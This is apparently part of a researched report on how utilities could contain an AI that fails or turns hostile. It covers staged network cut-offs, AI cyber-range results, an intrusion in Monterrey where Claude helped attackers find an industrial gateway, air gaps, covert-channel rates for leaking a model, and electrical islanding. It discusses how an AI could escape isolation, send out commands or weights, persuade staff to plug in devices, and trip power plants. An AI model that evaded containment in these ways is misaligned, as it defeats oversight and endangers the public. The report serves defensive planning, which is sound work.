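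The three-month target comes from 2025 guidance in which the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators to be able to cut vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The joint text of July 2026 specifies only an "extended period". Neither document includes a test in which an operator ran this way for three months. The target is still useful in planning for an AI failure, because meeting it requires a utility to plan beyond the first weekend for staff rotas, spare parts, missed patches and data arriving on removable media. It is not known whether three months is long enough to find and remove an AI.

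The 2025 guidance pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems completely from offline copies that staff have already tested. The Directorate says this becomes necessary if the attacker acted before isolation or left something to trigger afterwards, if the isolation was incomplete, if nobody is confident that the attacker has gone, or if the normal backups are no longer trustworthy. All four conditions could apply to an AI that had been running on a control server for months, and any backup old enough to predate the AI would be badly out of date.

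### Five stages, two locations for the AI

The agencies' fictitious transmission company plans to disconnect in five stages as the threat grows, each with a trigger defined in advance. It disconnects gradually to protect the business, since the early stages cause little disruption and remove some of the routes an attacker could use. The last two columns of the table below are inferences about how each stage would affect an AI.

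| Stage | What the company disconnects | AI in a distant cloud | AI on the company's control servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Loses routes through stolen staff logins | Unaffected, while off-site engineers lose access |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from within company premises | Loses routes through hijacked office computers | Unaffected, while more staff lose access |
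| 3 | All links between OT and other company networks | Loses any remaining route through the office network | Loses its route into the office network |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other organisations' OT | Loses some routes through other utilities | Loses some routes to other utilities |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Cut off, apart from changes it has already made | Confined, but still in command of the company's breakers |

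The plan suits the cloud-hosted case fairly well because every stage closes a route the AI might be using, and the least disruptive stages come first. The main danger is that the plan omits a link, such as a modem that a vendor installed in a substation and the company never recorded.

This order is nearly the reverse of what is needed to contain an AI on the control servers. The first two stages don't restrict the AI, but they take access away from people who might have noticed or stopped it. Its connections out of the company stay open until stages 3 to 5. If it monitors network connections, it will also see from the early stages that more are coming. A company that suspects its own AI should therefore go directly to stage 5, or at least cut its outside links before it restricts its engineers.

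Even stage 5 is incomplete in that case, because it leaves out the cut between the control servers and the substations. The agencies assume the attacker is trying to get in, so they put the servers and substations inside one boundary. They do recommend isolation points within critical networks to contain attacks and evict intruders faster, but none of the five stages uses one.

### Cooling Tower and its successor

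The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks to see how far an AI can get by itself. One, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. As of April 2026, no model had completed it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the result revealed little about its skill with control equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

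AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Cooling Tower success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A low success rate also offers less protection if nobody notices the failures, because the AI can try again. At 30 percent per attempt, an AI that made five independent attempts would get through at least once about 83 percent of the time.

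AISI's simulated networks of that period were small and had no security staff, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model began with access to the network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that experts build these networks with a chain of vulnerabilities leading from the entry point to the goal, so Cooling Tower had a way through by design. A completed run shows that a model can find and follow such a path, but it does not show that the model can get through a boundary without a built-in path.

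AISI's harder range, "Zero Energy", has no deliberately planted attack path. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

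AISI published the results in early December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The article also lists AISI's caveats that it had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and that no person or AI was responding to alarms. The network had no control equipment, so the test is at most evidence about the office side of a utility.

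One caveat is that a configuration error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The outer boundary therefore went largely untested, and AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version. The error occurred even though a specialist team had spent months on a small network and government experts had reviewed its security design. A utility with thousands of devices and decades of changes is unlikely to do better with configuration alone.

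Some evidence also suggests that strong defences still work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found high success rates in simulated network attacks but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51. If this holds in real networks, AI may improve faster at crossing network boundaries than at avoiding detection, which would give an operator monitoring the network a chance to cut the link.

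### A test on real control equipment

On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and technology contractor, published the results of a test closer to a real plant. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. The network has corporate, intermediate and production zones, much like those in the Purdue model. The company gave two unnamed frontier models the boundaries of the subnetworks and general directions, but no technical documents.

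The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, they were operating in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after breaking through the outer boundary, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). They needed human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing any physical effect, so they weren't fully autonomous. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, chose both the defences and the goals. The study is good evidence that layered zones alone do not stop such models, but weak evidence about how often they would get through at a well-run utility.

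InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study, says that firewalls, segmentation and protection on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. In one run, a local control setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. That setting was on the equipment itself, so it would also have worked against an AI already inside the network boundaries. In other cases, the models looked for a different method or route.

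The study also found that one SCADA gateway had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the models had identified. From that gateway, the models could have sent commands to the controllers and falsified the operators' screens at the same time. Such a gateway is hard for an outside attacker to reach, but an operator-hosted AI might run on it from the first day. An owner could divide the controllers among several smaller zones, each with its own gateway, and give the AI access to only one. The AI would then see only part of the plant, and a system that helps balance a whole grid needs to see more.

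The most useful result of these experiments may be how long the crossings took. Booz Allen's fastest reported crossing took 16 minutes, while the quickest run through Zero Energy took more than five hours. The models, goals and networks were too different for a strict comparison. Still, a response plan that requires managers to meet before each stage might work at the slower speed but would fail at the faster one. Hardening the boundary is worth the money if it delays a crossing long enough for someone to unplug the cable.

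In an earlier study, Frenos, a security vendor, asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems and judged that the best three produced workable plans in about 90 percent of attempts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the models worked from supplied information and sometimes assumed access they did not have. Segmentation is meant to deny that access, so the study hardly tests segmentation and deserves less weight.

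### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations, and the attacker used the commercial AI models Claude and GPT for much of the technical work. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos's report, *AI in the Breach*, draws on more than 350 recovered items, mostly AI-written programs.

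The attacker had shown no interest in the water utility's control systems. While surveying the office network, Claude identified a server that linked it to the plant's equipment, recognised the server's importance and recommended it as a target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network, and that people working by hand would have needed considerably longer. Attempts to log in to the server failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

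This was at best a weak success for segmentation. The boundary held, but the gateway was visible from the office network, and only a single password protected its management page. A buffer zone would have put at least one more machine in the attacker's way. The attacker also had other goals and gave up after two rounds of attempts. An AI with a reason to reach the pumps, and nobody to tell it to move on, might have continued for weeks.

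The attack also came from the outside, under human direction. Dragos wrote that it had not seen AI carry out autonomous attacks on industrial systems, and the attack provides no evidence about an AI trying to get out of a control network. It is mainly relevant to the cloud-hosted case. An AI that gets into a utility's office network can work out for itself which server leads to the plant, so an operator cannot rely on a crossing being hard to find.

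### How strong ordinary boundaries are

Laboratory tests matter less if real networks are weaker than the ones tested. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Given the security practices his agency commonly sees, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

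The Australian Signals Directorate expects some operators to struggle at first to isolate their control networks completely, and notes that many are tied to long engineering contracts written without cybersecurity in mind. Attackers have already been getting through. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

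Utilities replace control equipment slowly, and a firewall rule that a utility writes this year may still be in force a decade later. Capable models spread faster, and Haigh expects those with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to become openly downloadable during 2027, letting anyone run them without the developer's safeguards. Among other things, Haigh advises companies to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, and to take systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them.

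## Air gaps

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". For example, a person might carry a disk across a room from one computer to another. An operator that puts a control system behind an air gap still has to move data in and out this way, because engineers need to install updates and new relay settings, and planners need the readings.

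### What counts as an air gap

Shirey's wording leaves some doubt about radio links. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal in a standards group to remove that doubt by adding the words "or wirelessly". The addition matters for utilities because their substations may have mobile or satellite links.

Vendors use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, and describes them as less secure than physical gaps. A gap that exists only in the settings of connected machines is not an air gap by Shirey's definition.

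A plant that gets its updates on a USB stick still has an air gap, because nothing crosses until a person plugs the stick in. That person controls when the stick crosses but may not control everything on it. If malware on an office computer has added a hidden file to the stick, that file crosses too.

A plant network with an outgoing data diode has no air gap, since a fibre connects it to the outside and carries measurements out automatically. An AI on the plant's own servers could also send data out over that fibre.

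A site with an unrecorded maintenance modem has no air gap, even if everyone who works there believes it does. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to list vendors' emergency access as well as their routine access. A modem that a vendor uses only once a year still breaks the air gap, because someone outside can connect to the plant through it.

In 2026, AI agents under test at more than one developer reached outside systems from environments that staff had assumed, without verifying, were isolated. An operator verifies an air gap by searching for every cable and radio and trying to send a message across the gap.

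### Permanent gaps and gaps made on demand

A system that its operator disconnects only in emergencies has no air gap until staff unplug the last link. A gap created at that point can't stop a failure that has already spread into or out of the system.

A permanent air gap leaves a cloud-hosted AI no link to the plant, so it works even if the operator hasn't detected the AI. However, the plant must always do without remote maintenance, live data exchange and cloud tools. A plant that disconnects only in an emergency keeps those benefits until then, but the gap helps only if someone cuts the links early enough, and it doesn't remove anything that has already entered. Staff at a permanently isolated plant also routinely check storage media brought into the plant, which staff at a plant that disconnects on demand may have to do for the first time during a crisis.

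A grid control room needs live contact with the system operator and other utilities, so it can realistically be air-gapped from outside networks only on demand. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that even this may not be feasible at every site when operators are widely spread or depend on internet-facing services. It advises those operators to concentrate on strengthening the boundary of their control networks. A utility can still permanently air-gap smaller things, such as the safety system of one power plant or the backups it would use to rebuild its servers.

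### Stuxnet

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. Many analysts believe that the United States built it with Israeli help. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses what its creators tried to achieve. In a passage quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), Langner explains that they avoided the plant's own defences by infecting contractors, who had legitimate access and weaker security, and who sooner or later carried their mobile devices and USB sticks into the plant.

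According to university course notes from LMU (2026), the malware then moved from a USB drive to a Windows workstation, into project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers, and finally into the controllers themselves. It checked for two controller models, for motor drives from two particular manufacturers and for drive frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range in which the centrifuges ran. It did nothing to the machinery unless all of these matched.

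The version of Stuxnet found in 2010 interfered with the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. An earlier, more sophisticated version had attacked the pressure inside the centrifuges, and it might never have been discovered without the later one. An air gap can therefore make an intrusion harder to discover as well as harder to carry out.

Stuxnet's creators had to know the plant in detail beforehand. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, a review of attacks on electricity systems, describes this as a general limit on attacks by USB drive. Because attackers can run only what they worked out in advance and get no immediate feedback, the review concludes that such attacks would probably be local and of medium impact.

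An AI inside the gap could weaken that limit, because it could study the plant and adapt without contacting anyone outside. An ordinary engineering workstation may not be able to run it, but a utility that hosts an AI on its own control servers has already installed the necessary hardware.

### The usual way in

Stuxnet's route was typical. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all were built for some form of spying, though at least one also included sabotage. In most cases, the attackers worked remotely. They first infected a computer with internet access, then placed malicious code on any USB drive plugged into it. In rarer cases, they seem to have had a person on site to prepare the drive and collect it.

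About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attacker could not change their instructions once the frameworks had crossed the gap. The others also carried commands in on the drive, though most accepted only a few, such as a request for certain files. Several had been active for years before anyone exposed them. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a later ESET report describes a group called GoldenJackal that used USB drives to steal from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

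ESET's review is good evidence of how malware crosses air gaps, but it is a poor guide to how often air gaps hold, because it covers only malware that somebody found and made public, and nobody counts the attempts that failed.

*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists other ways into an air-gapped network: software or hardware tampered with at a supplier, configuration errors, insiders, and employees who have been tricked. An AI takes the supplier route in the vendor-wide case. Guri also notes that the Department of Defense banned removable flash drives from government computers after malware infected a classified US military network in 2008. A utility could do the same, but it would still need some way to bring in updates.

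### What a covert channel could carry

Researchers have shown that an infected computer can also leak data without anyone carrying a storage device across the gap. The malware varies something that a nearby sensor can pick up, such as light, sound, heat, radio waves or the current in the mains wiring. According to Guri's review, heat can carry data only between adjacent computers, while a camera with a direct view of a blinking light can read it from tens or hundreds of metres away. ESET found no confirmed real attack that used such a channel.

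The table below lists rates that Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) collected in *SPECTER*, along with the fastest rate, which was reported in *LED-it-GO* (2017). The last two columns are calculated from those rates for a 100-character command (800 bits) and a one-terabyte model.

| Signal | Highest reported rate | Time for a short command | Time for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat | 8 bits an hour | About 4 days | Over 100 million years |
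| USB power control | 1 bit a second | 13 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| Internal speaker | 20 bits a second | 40 seconds | About 13,000 years |
| Radio waves from USB data transfers | 640 bits a second | 1.3 seconds | About 400 years |
| Current in the mains wiring | 1,000 bits a second | 0.8 seconds | About 250 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits a second | 0.2 seconds | About 63 years |

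A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending a terabyte at 4,000 bits a second would take about 63 years, which is too long for a large model to leave a plant this way. A much smaller model might, since a gigabyte would take about 23 days at the same rate. A person could also carry the whole large model out in one trip on a pocket-sized terabyte drive.

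All these rates come from favourable conditions. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* that such attacks require malware already on the isolated computer, a receiver within range and nothing that disturbs the signal. They add that distance and speed are limited in real situations. Choi and colleagues received radio signals with an antenna touching the USB cable, which would be hard to arrange in a locked substation.

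A short message, however, such as a password or a signal to start, would cross most of these channels in seconds or minutes. Such messages are most useful to an AI in the vendor-wide case, where copies already exist on both sides of the gap and only need to coordinate. A command from outside would need something inside that could receive it, and most of the laboratory channels only send data outwards.

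### Staying disconnected for months

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that long isolation causes systems to miss patches, makes it harder for outsiders to see what is happening on them, and increases the risk from infected removable media.

Missed patches matter little until an infected USB stick reaches the system or the operator reconnects equipment that is months out of date. An AI already on the control servers, however, could use the unpatched flaws throughout the isolation to spread between machines. In the vendor-wide case, the patches may come from the supplier whose product has failed, so the utility would have to choose between known flaws and software it no longer trusts.

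Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers. Air-gapped machines send none, and ESET gives this as one reason malware on them takes longer to discover. Outside specialists who would normally monitor a network remotely have to travel to the plant or wait for someone to bring them copies of the logs.

An operator that has cut dozens of links relies more on removable media, such as USB sticks and disks, to replace some of them, and these media also become harder to check. Staff usually scan each one on a dedicated machine, a practice known as sheep dipping, but the Directorate points out that this machine may not get updates either. It could then miss recent malware. Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET cautions that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits, and systems tend to become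 outdated during long isolation.

The Directorate also expects operators to compete for the same vendors, system integrators and incident responders in a crisis. If twenty utilities disconnect at once, a few specialists may travel from plant to plant with the same laptops, much as the contractors did at Natanz. A utility could avoid the shared laptops by lending each visitor a clean one that never leaves the site.

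### Could isolation hold against a far more capable AI?

Malware written by people has crossed air gaps, so a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might do so easily. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, however, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that such an AI would still be bound by limits from computational complexity, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

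In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. The defenders add layers as the AI's assumed abilities grow. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text could equally stand for any message of that length, so no amount of intelligence or computing power will recover the right one. The AI can still try to steal the key, but each layer makes it use more time, computing power or energy and gives people a better chance of noticing.

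The covert-channel rates illustrate the same idea, although an AI might find a faster channel than researchers have. Like a utility's encrypted links to its substations, the one-time pad doesn't protect against an AI on the control servers.

A published reply to the RAND report agrees that containment deserves more work but doubts that these safeguards would be effective. It notes that Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and that an AI could get past shielding and encryption by manipulating people and might need very little bandwidth. If human attackers have defeated many of these measures, there is little reason to expect the measures to stop something smarter.

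The reply also argues that Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach may be too slow, because it requires repeated and thorough security reviews that could take years, while an AI's abilities might grow much faster. The approach would also have to cover a great many things, including weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. An AI that developed new science could perhaps avoid the protected systems altogether. According to the reply, the approach would still bring a large benefit if it worked, because defences around infrastructure would also protect against people who misuse an obedient AI.

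The objection about scale is much weaker for a single sector, because a utility can count its substations and doesn't have to protect the world's food supply. The objection about speed is harder to answer, since utilities take years to install separate fibre and switches. Stuxnet is strong evidence against an air gap with loosely controlled media, but weaker evidence against one whose operator strictly limits what people carry across. Vermeer's pessimism about fighting an AI that has already spread worldwide doesn't rule out protecting a single sector this way, because these safeguards would be in place before the AI attacked.

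### People as a crossing

Every air gap depends on the people who carry data across it. More than a decade ago, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran a role-playing experiment in which he played a superintelligent AI shut in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers refused. The experiment shows that one person is an unreliable barrier, but it was a game with a human persuader, so utilities can't use its success rate for planning.

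Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider persuasion one of the AI's less certain options, because it can fail and a failed attempt may reveal what the AI is doing. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret key among several holders so that no one can use it alone. The critical reply calls this one of the stronger parts of their argument, but questions whether it would reduce the AI's chances to almost nothing.

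Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one employee to plug in an unapproved device. If three employees must agree and each decides independently, its chance falls to 2.7 percent. In practice, the same false alarm on the same screens might convince all three, which would bring the chance back towards 30 percent. The AI could also try repeatedly. With 20 independent attempts at 2.7 percent each, it would have about a 42 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody reported an early attempt. Staff therefore need an easy way to report odd requests, and the people who approve a crossing should get their information from a source the AI cannot alter.

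The Natanz contractors apparently did not know what they were carrying, so nobody had to persuade them to bring it in. A second signature would have helped only if the second person had examined the drive. For a software update, that person could compare the file's digital fingerprint with one the vendor had sent by another route. This would reveal whether someone had altered the file on the way, but not whether the vendor had built an AI into the genuine product.

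An operator can also make a data link easier to cut than to restore by letting any shift supervisor unplug it but requiring several people to agree before anyone reconnects it.

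## Electrical islands and how they are formed

A utility behind an air gap still shares its frequency with the rest of the grid until it also disconnects the alternating-current power lines between them. It then becomes an electrical island, which runs at its own frequency. An island can be as small as a hospital on its own generator or as large as a country. *Smart Grid Security* (2016) lists islanding, reserves and load shedding among the ways to reduce the effect of an attack on a grid. It treats eliminating the attack as a separate step, which can involve replacing compromised components.

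### What an island needs to survive

Supply and demand have to balance inside the island from the moment the lines open. A region that was importing 300 megawatts is suddenly 300 megawatts short, and its frequency falls. A region that was exporting has too much power, and its frequency rises until power plants start disconnecting to avoid damage. Operators who have time can adjust their plants beforehand until almost nothing flows over the lines they mean to open. In *Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe* (2025), Kutjuns, head of research at the Latvian grid operator, reports that demand was 3,285 megawatts and generation 3,281 when the Baltic states left the Russian-run grid in February 2025.

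That balance soon shifts, because customers switch things on and off and plants fail. An island therefore needs enough fast reserves, or spare capacity that responds within seconds, to replace its largest plant. On a large grid, thousands of plants together provide these reserves. A 600-megawatt plant provides well under 1 percent of continental Europe's electricity but would provide about 18 percent in an island the size of the Baltic one.

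At least one generator also has to set the island's frequency and hold it at the target by raising and lowering its output. Conventional plants do this with large rotating generators. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries mostly connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current without a spinning mass locked to the grid. Most inverters today are grid-following, meaning they measure the existing voltage wave and feed in current in step with it. If nothing else on the island creates that wave, they shut down, however sunny or windy it is.

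A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage wave, much as a rotating generator does, so a battery with one can keep an island running or start it from a complete shutdown. But the battery can supply only the energy it has stored. Most inverters also cannot greatly exceed their normal current, even briefly, which makes short circuits harder for protective relays to detect.

*Quantifying the Unintentional Islanding Risk* (2026) simulates a small local network that combines grid-following inverters with one rotating generator. When the generator controlled voltage and frequency, the island kept running at every inertia level tested, although lower inertia caused larger initial swings. The study treats this as a hazard because solar inverters normally detect an island by its abnormal frequency or voltage and then switch off, and here neither went far enough out of range. For an operator who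 wants an island, the risk is the opposite, because a rough separation may cause the same protection to disconnect the solar panels when the island needs them.

Voltage is a more local problem than frequency. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines and is hard to send over long distances. An island can therefore have enough reactive power overall but too little in one area. *Optimization-based Islanding of Power Networks using Piecewise Linear AC Power Flow* (Trodden, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2013) describes such a case on a standard 24-bus test grid. (A bus is a point, usually in a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect.) Both islands had enough capacity for real power, which does useful work, and for reactive power, yet the voltage at one bus fell to 64 percent of normal. The cut had removed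 a cable that supplied reactive power and left behind a device that absorbs it.

### How fast the frequency falls

The inertia of the spinning machines limits how fast the frequency falls after an island loses a power plant. At first, it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency in hertz, ΔP is the missing power in megawatts, and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines at normal speed, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). The result is in hertz per second. The formula includes a 2 because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing the machines by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of their energy.

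Kutjuns gives the stored energy of the Baltic system at separation as 30,742 MW·s, although his slide misprints the unit. If a plant supplying 400 megawatts had failed at that point, the frequency would have fallen at 50 × 400 / (2 × 30,742), or about 0.33 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would have dropped from 50 to 49 hertz in about 3 seconds. With ten times the stored energy, the same loss would take about 31 seconds to cause that drop.

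The Baltic operators had prepared by building synchronous condensers, large machines that spin in step with the grid without generating power. They planned nine, with a combined inertia of 17,100 MW·s, and had completed six by the day of separation. If the nine are equal in size, the six would have supplied about 11,400 MW·s, more than a third of the system's total inertia. Without them, the 400-megawatt loss would have brought the frequency to 49 hertz in about two seconds.

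The formula describes only the first moments, because motors draw less power as they slow and turbine valves begin to open within seconds. Batteries can respond faster than turbines, and Lithuania had 200 megawatts of batteries in service at the time of the separation. If they had delivered all of that at once, they would have halved both the shortfall and the rate of fall.

Splitting a grid makes each part easier to destabilise, because an island has only the inertia of the machines inside it, while its largest plant is as big as before. This is a serious problem if the AI is inside the island. Operators usually size their reserves for the loss of one or two large units, but an AI with access to several plants could trip them together. A sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts would have cut the Baltic island's frequency to 49 hertz in little more than a second. Islanding would protect the neighbours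 from that disturbance but make it worse for customers inside the island.

### Automatic load shedding

Control room operators can't decide anything in three seconds, so engineers leave load shedding to relays in the substations. In continental Europe, these relays usually disconnect the first block of customers when the grid's frequency falls to 49 hertz, and more at lower frequencies.

Suppose each block in the Baltic example is 5 percent of demand, or 164 megawatts. Disconnecting the first block reduces the shortfall from 400 to 236 megawatts and slows the fall in frequency from 0.33 to 0.19 hertz per second. Disconnecting the second reduces the shortfall to 72 megawatts. Disconnecting a third would create a small surplus, and the frequency would begin to recover. Faster reserves might make the third disconnection unnecessary.

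The scheme needs time between the steps. If a relay and its breaker take 0.3 seconds to act, the frequency drops another 0.1 hertz before the first customers are disconnected. In an island with a tenth of the stored energy, the same loss would lower the frequency by 1 hertz in that time. Several blocks might then disconnect almost at once, and the frequency could rise too high.

Load-shedding relays act on local measurements, so they keep working if an AI has taken over the control servers, unless it has also changed the relays' settings. But they respond the same way whether a plant has failed or an AI has tripped it. By disconnecting generators, an AI could make the relays black out customers whose breakers it cannot access.

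### Choosing which lines to open

Controlled islanding means deliberately splitting a grid along lines chosen so that the parts survive. Engineers use an optimisation program to choose which lines to open, how much of each customer group's demand to disconnect and how far to change each generator's output, finding the least costly combination that keeps every island within its limits. The number of ways to set the lines open or closed doubles with each added line. A common test grid with 39 buses and 46 lines has about 70 trillion, though most of them make no sense as islands.

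The program also has to keep the right generators together. After a large disturbance, generators swing slightly ahead of and behind one another, but some groups, which engineers call coherent, swing together because strong lines join them. If an island combines generators from different groups, they may fall out of step and cause it to collapse, even if its supply matches its demand.

Keeping generators coherent within each island can conflict with balancing supply and demand. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) divided the 39-bus grid into three islands. Optimizing only for coherence left a mismatch of 758 megawatts between supply and demand. Giving nearly all the weight to balance reduced the mismatch to 28.5 megawatts but raised the measure of poor coherence by 21 percent. A compromise gave a mismatch of 241 megawatts, compared with 330 for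 an established method that chooses the generator groups first and the lines afterwards.

*A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees*, by Niu, Sahanbandu and colleagues (2023), adds the condition that each island contain a generator that can start without outside power. The table compares their method with Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, in dividing a test grid into two islands.

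| Test grid | Time with Gurobi | Time with the new method | Lines opened (Gurobi / new method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 2.4 seconds | 101 seconds | 9 / 5 |
| 300 buses | 7.9 seconds | 92 seconds | 14 / 4 |
| 500 buses | 16 seconds | 131 seconds | 34 / 11 |
| 2,383 buses (Poland) | Ran out of memory | 336 seconds | None found / 3 |

Gurobi was much faster on the smaller grids, partly because its version of the problem left out generator coherence. Only the new method found an answer for the Polish grid, and it took 22 minutes to divide that grid into three islands. All of these times are too long for the first seconds after a failure, when inertia, reserves and load shedding have to keep the grid running. An operator would need to calculate the cut in advance or start calculating it while the trouble was still developing slowly.

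There may be time to form islands during a cascade, in which each failure overloads something else. *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2023) divides a cascade into three phases. In the first, failures spread slowly, and load shedding or islanding can still limit the damage. The second phase is fast and leaves few options, and in the third the failures slow down because so much has already stopped. This pattern comes from past blackouts and simulations, but an AI that controlled many breakers could skip the slow phase by opening them all at once.

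### Splitting a real grid in advance

Operators can prepare much more easily for a threat they know about in advance. *Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (Biswas, Bernabeu and Picarelli, 2019) examines how PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, might split its network if it had intelligence of an attack but did not know the target. Two of the three authors worked at PJM. Their model included 20,437 buses in PJM's area alone, far more than the usual test grids.

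Researchers simplified the problem of dividing the PJM network into islands by treating each transmission zone as a single point and grouping zones that exchange a lot of power. They then simulated summer and winter peaks and a mild spring day. Splitting the network into two islands required no load shedding in any of the three cases. With three islands, PJM would have had to disconnect 30 megawatts of demand at the summer peak, when total demand was 163,600 megawatts.

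By comparison, Trodden and colleagues had to shed 311 megawatts, about 5 percent of demand, to split the 39-bus grid along its coherent generator groups. The grids are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the difference probably comes from preparation. Trodden and colleagues designed their method for sudden disturbances, and their tests gave generators only two minutes to adjust their output to balance the new islands. In the PJM study, operators first shifted generation between the future islands, by as much as 4,500 megawatts in one of them.

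Biswas and colleagues checked only whether each PJM island could run steadily once it existed. They did not simulate the separation or work out the order in which to open the lines. Cutting PJM off from its neighbours completely would mean switching 212 lines. The best boundaries changed with the season, so a utility could not prepare one set of isolation points and use it all year.

In the study, each zone has a single owner, so no utility's control room has to run equipment in two islands. The researchers chose this for other reasons, but it would help with containment because the electrical boundary then follows ownership, as control network boundaries often do. If an AI were on one utility's servers, most or all of the breakers it could operate would be inside one island.

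### Isolating a suspect region

Most islanding programs divide the grid into the parts that will run best, without being given a particular region to isolate. Trodden and colleagues added the option to specify one. The operator lists the buses and lines that seem likely to cause trouble, and the program must put all of those buses in one section, which may consist of one or more islands. The program chooses the rest of the boundary.

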